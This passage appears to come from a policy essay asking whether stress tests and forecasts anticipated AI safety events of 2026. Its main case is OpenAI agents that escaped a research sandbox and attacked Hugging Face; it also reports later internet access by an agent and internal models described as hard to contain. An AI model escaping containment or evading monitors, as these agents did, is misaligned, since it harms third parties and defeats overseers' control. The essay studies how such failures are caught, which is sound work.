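This is close to what Dewar's team wanted planners to do. It is good evidence that a company will stop for a week or two after an incident, but weaker evidence that one will stop for as long as safety requires, as Anthropic had promised to do. Whether OpenAI stopped "on its own" is also debatable. No law made it pause, but several state attorneys general had written to the company on 4 August about the Hugging Face attack, and federal investigators were already looking into it.

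Anthropic delayed a training run in November, although no promise required it to. A planner who relied on companies' written commitments would have misjudged Anthropic twice in one year.

### Does the danger begin at release?

OpenAI long planned to control risks mainly at release. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it wouldn't deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Only models at the "Critical" level also needed such safeguards during development. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covered models deployed externally, and internal ones only "in some cases".

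Two months later, the attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's research environment. California's attorney general alleges that it lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that during testing OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards that it puts on its public models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first evidence of a possibly Critical model concerned Astra, which wasn't involved in the attack. The models that attacked Hugging Face had apparently not reached the level at which the framework required protection during development.

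Two warnings about this assumption pass the test. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put the decisive danger inside a company using an unreleased model for research. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues argued that auditors should examine internal models as well as released ones. Neither described agents breaking out of a test to attack another company, but both identified the assumption that failed. The earlier table for the audit goal also lists this assumption, but it was written in December 2026, after the failure, so it doesn't show foresight.

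Both warnings were right but had little visible effect. OpenAI's May framework came out after them and still concentrated on released models. The company changed its approach after the attack, and wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model now has to pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before its release. This improves on a single check at release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in research, so neither review would have caught them. OpenAI relies on other measures during research, including network barriers, constant monitoring and teams of its own models that try to break out. OpenAI's *Towards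 safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The assumption matters more as the gap between internal and public models widens. On 24 November, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these stronger models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company that kept its most dangerous models internal could meet the example goal, an independent audit before every frontier release, without letting an auditor see them.

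### Do officials keep to a law's purpose?

In August 2024, Neil Chilson warned that ambitious officials would use the broad wording of California's SB 1047 against famous AI companies. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, so nobody can check what officials would have done with it. Officials have still investigated and sued AI companies under older laws.

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands run to 50 pages for each company. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). In November, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance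 laws.

| | Chilson's imagined prosecutor | FTC | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | SB 1047 | Power over unfair or deceptive practices | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws |
| Starting point | A software failure | An investigation that began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack | The Hugging Face attack and other escapes |
| Model's part in the harm | It missed somebody else's error | Still under investigation | Its agents allegedly carried out the attack |
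| Use of the company's documents | To find a safety requirement it missed | To examine incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | To argue that its safety assurances were misleading |
| Action so far | A case that puts pressure on the company to settle | Demands for documents and testimony | A lawsuit |

Chilson's warning has a date and describes specific conduct, and parts of it match what has happened. Officials chose famous companies and are comparing those companies' statements about safety with their conduct. But the prediction isn't very surprising, because consumer protection agencies often investigate large technology companies, and the FTC had already taken action against Facebook, as Chilson pointed out.

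The larger difficulty is that the officials may be using these laws as intended. If a company tells customers that it tests its models in a secure environment, and the environment isn't secure, asking whether it misled them is ordinary consumer protection. The link between the model and the harm is also much more direct in California's case than in Chilson's scenario. An investigation can still be burdensome, and Anthropic has said the FTC's could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. A settlement that dictated how to build a model, unrelated to anything the company had told customers, would be better evidence that the agency had gone beyond the law's purpose.

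There are some grounds for suspicion. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said that leading AI firms are trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would protect those firms from smaller competitors, according to Walker. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the demands for testimony appear to confirm this. But the warning wouldn't pass the test, because companies list many risks in such filings and the word "continue" shows that Anthropic was describing scrutiny that had already started.

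California's newer AI law was too narrow, the opposite of the problem Chilson feared. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI incidents so far. Even a broad reading of the law couldn't cover the attack, and the attorney general turned to laws that weren't written for AI.

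### What the tests missed

None of the scenarios or exercises described so far included a developer that lost control of its agents during a test and found out from the victim. The closest is probably RAND's Robot Insurgency, in which uncontrolled agents attack Los Angeles and nobody knows at first who is responsible. That exercise prepares officials for a national emergency. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and the first problem was that OpenAI, by its own account, didn't know about it for days.

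The tests also tended to assume that somebody understood how dangerous the models were. In RAND's exercises, officials struggled because they depended on companies for technical information. But Anthropic had complete access to its own models and still couldn't say whether they had crossed its thresholds, so a better-informed government would have received the same ambiguous results.

Stress tests are also poor at finding good surprises. People who set out to explain a failure have no reason to imagine a company cancelling the launch of its best model. Missing such surprises could lead planners to abandon a goal that would have worked, or to spend money on a hedge they don't need.

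It is hard to prove that nobody foresaw an event, because companies and governments run exercises they never publish. One of those may have included an attack much like the real one, but if so, the exercise evidently didn't prevent it.

### Did the tests change any plans?

By 1993, according to Dewar and colleagues, Army planners had used assumption-based planning for doctrine and personnel, but use is easier to document than improvement. Still, there are several cases in which people changed a plan after finding a weakness:

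| Plan | How the weakness came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft US Army doctrine | A search for hidden assumptions by Dewar's team | The doctrine addressed the possible loss of the lead in long-range weapons |
| AI Futures Project's policy priorities | Writing a scenario | Verification of treaties became more important |
| SB 1047 | Attacks by opponents, among other pressures | Legislators narrowed the bill |
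| Anthropic's promise to pause | More than two years of trying to carry it out | The company dropped the promise |
| OpenAI's safeguards for research | The attack on Hugging Face | Stronger isolation and much wider monitoring |

The Army, the AI Futures Project and California's legislators all changed documents that nobody had yet put into practice. Anthropic and OpenAI changed plans already in operation, in response to experience. These cases are few and unrepresentative, but they fit what one would expect, since a draft is easier to change than a plan in use. OpenAI says that its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

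OpenAI also improved its plan. In July, it learned from Hugging Face about the attack. It had not been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools, and by August it had widened its coverage. When an agent reached the internet in September, OpenAI's own monitors caught it. One success doesn't show that they would catch every escape, and the September agent only reached a chatbot, but the same kind of failure did far less harm the second time. A red team might have found the gap in June, with much less harm.

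Anthropic's revision is harder to judge. The company replaced its promise with both public goals that it will grade itself on and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It says it could have kept the old structure by making the later requirements easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic found real faults in its theory of how the policy would work, and its revision also removed the part that would have burdened the company most.

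Published cases probably overstate how often red teams change plans, because organisations that improve a plan after a red team's report have more reason to publicise it than those that ignore the report. The US Central Command case that Gerber describes is unusual because a member of the ignored team later wrote about it.

### Why good warnings go unused

Sometimes nobody has the job of checking an assumption. In the letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was secure or isolated. The letter doesn't establish why, but many people can rely on such a belief while each assumes someone else has tested it. A planner can prevent this by writing down who will check each load-bearing assumption, preferably someone with the power to stop the work.

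Anthropic's plan relied on the hope that governments would help, but the people who would have had to provide that help didn't work for the company and had never agreed to the plan.

Other warnings fail because no decision depends on them. Anthropic had signposts, its capability thresholds, but they weren't clear enough to persuade anyone outside the company. When a signpost can't be clear, planners can at least decide in advance how to respond to an ambiguous signal. OpenAI did this for its most serious security alerts in August. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Good signposts also take resources, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

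An organisation may also limit what its critics can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside researchers would get "employee level" access to assess the company's safety, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participating organisations and includes procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results, which will matter most when an assessor finds something the company would rather not publish.

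Anthropic explained in public which of its assumptions had failed, and many readers concluded that its promises were worthless. Another company might respond by publishing less. Lawsuits also give companies a reason not to list their vulnerable assumptions, because the list could become evidence that they knew about the danger. California's complaint already cites OpenAI's long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks. But a company that doesn't write down its assumptions will find it harder to notice when one fails. OpenAI's safety case had stated that the model couldn't reach the internet, so the company could explain precisely why it stopped in September.
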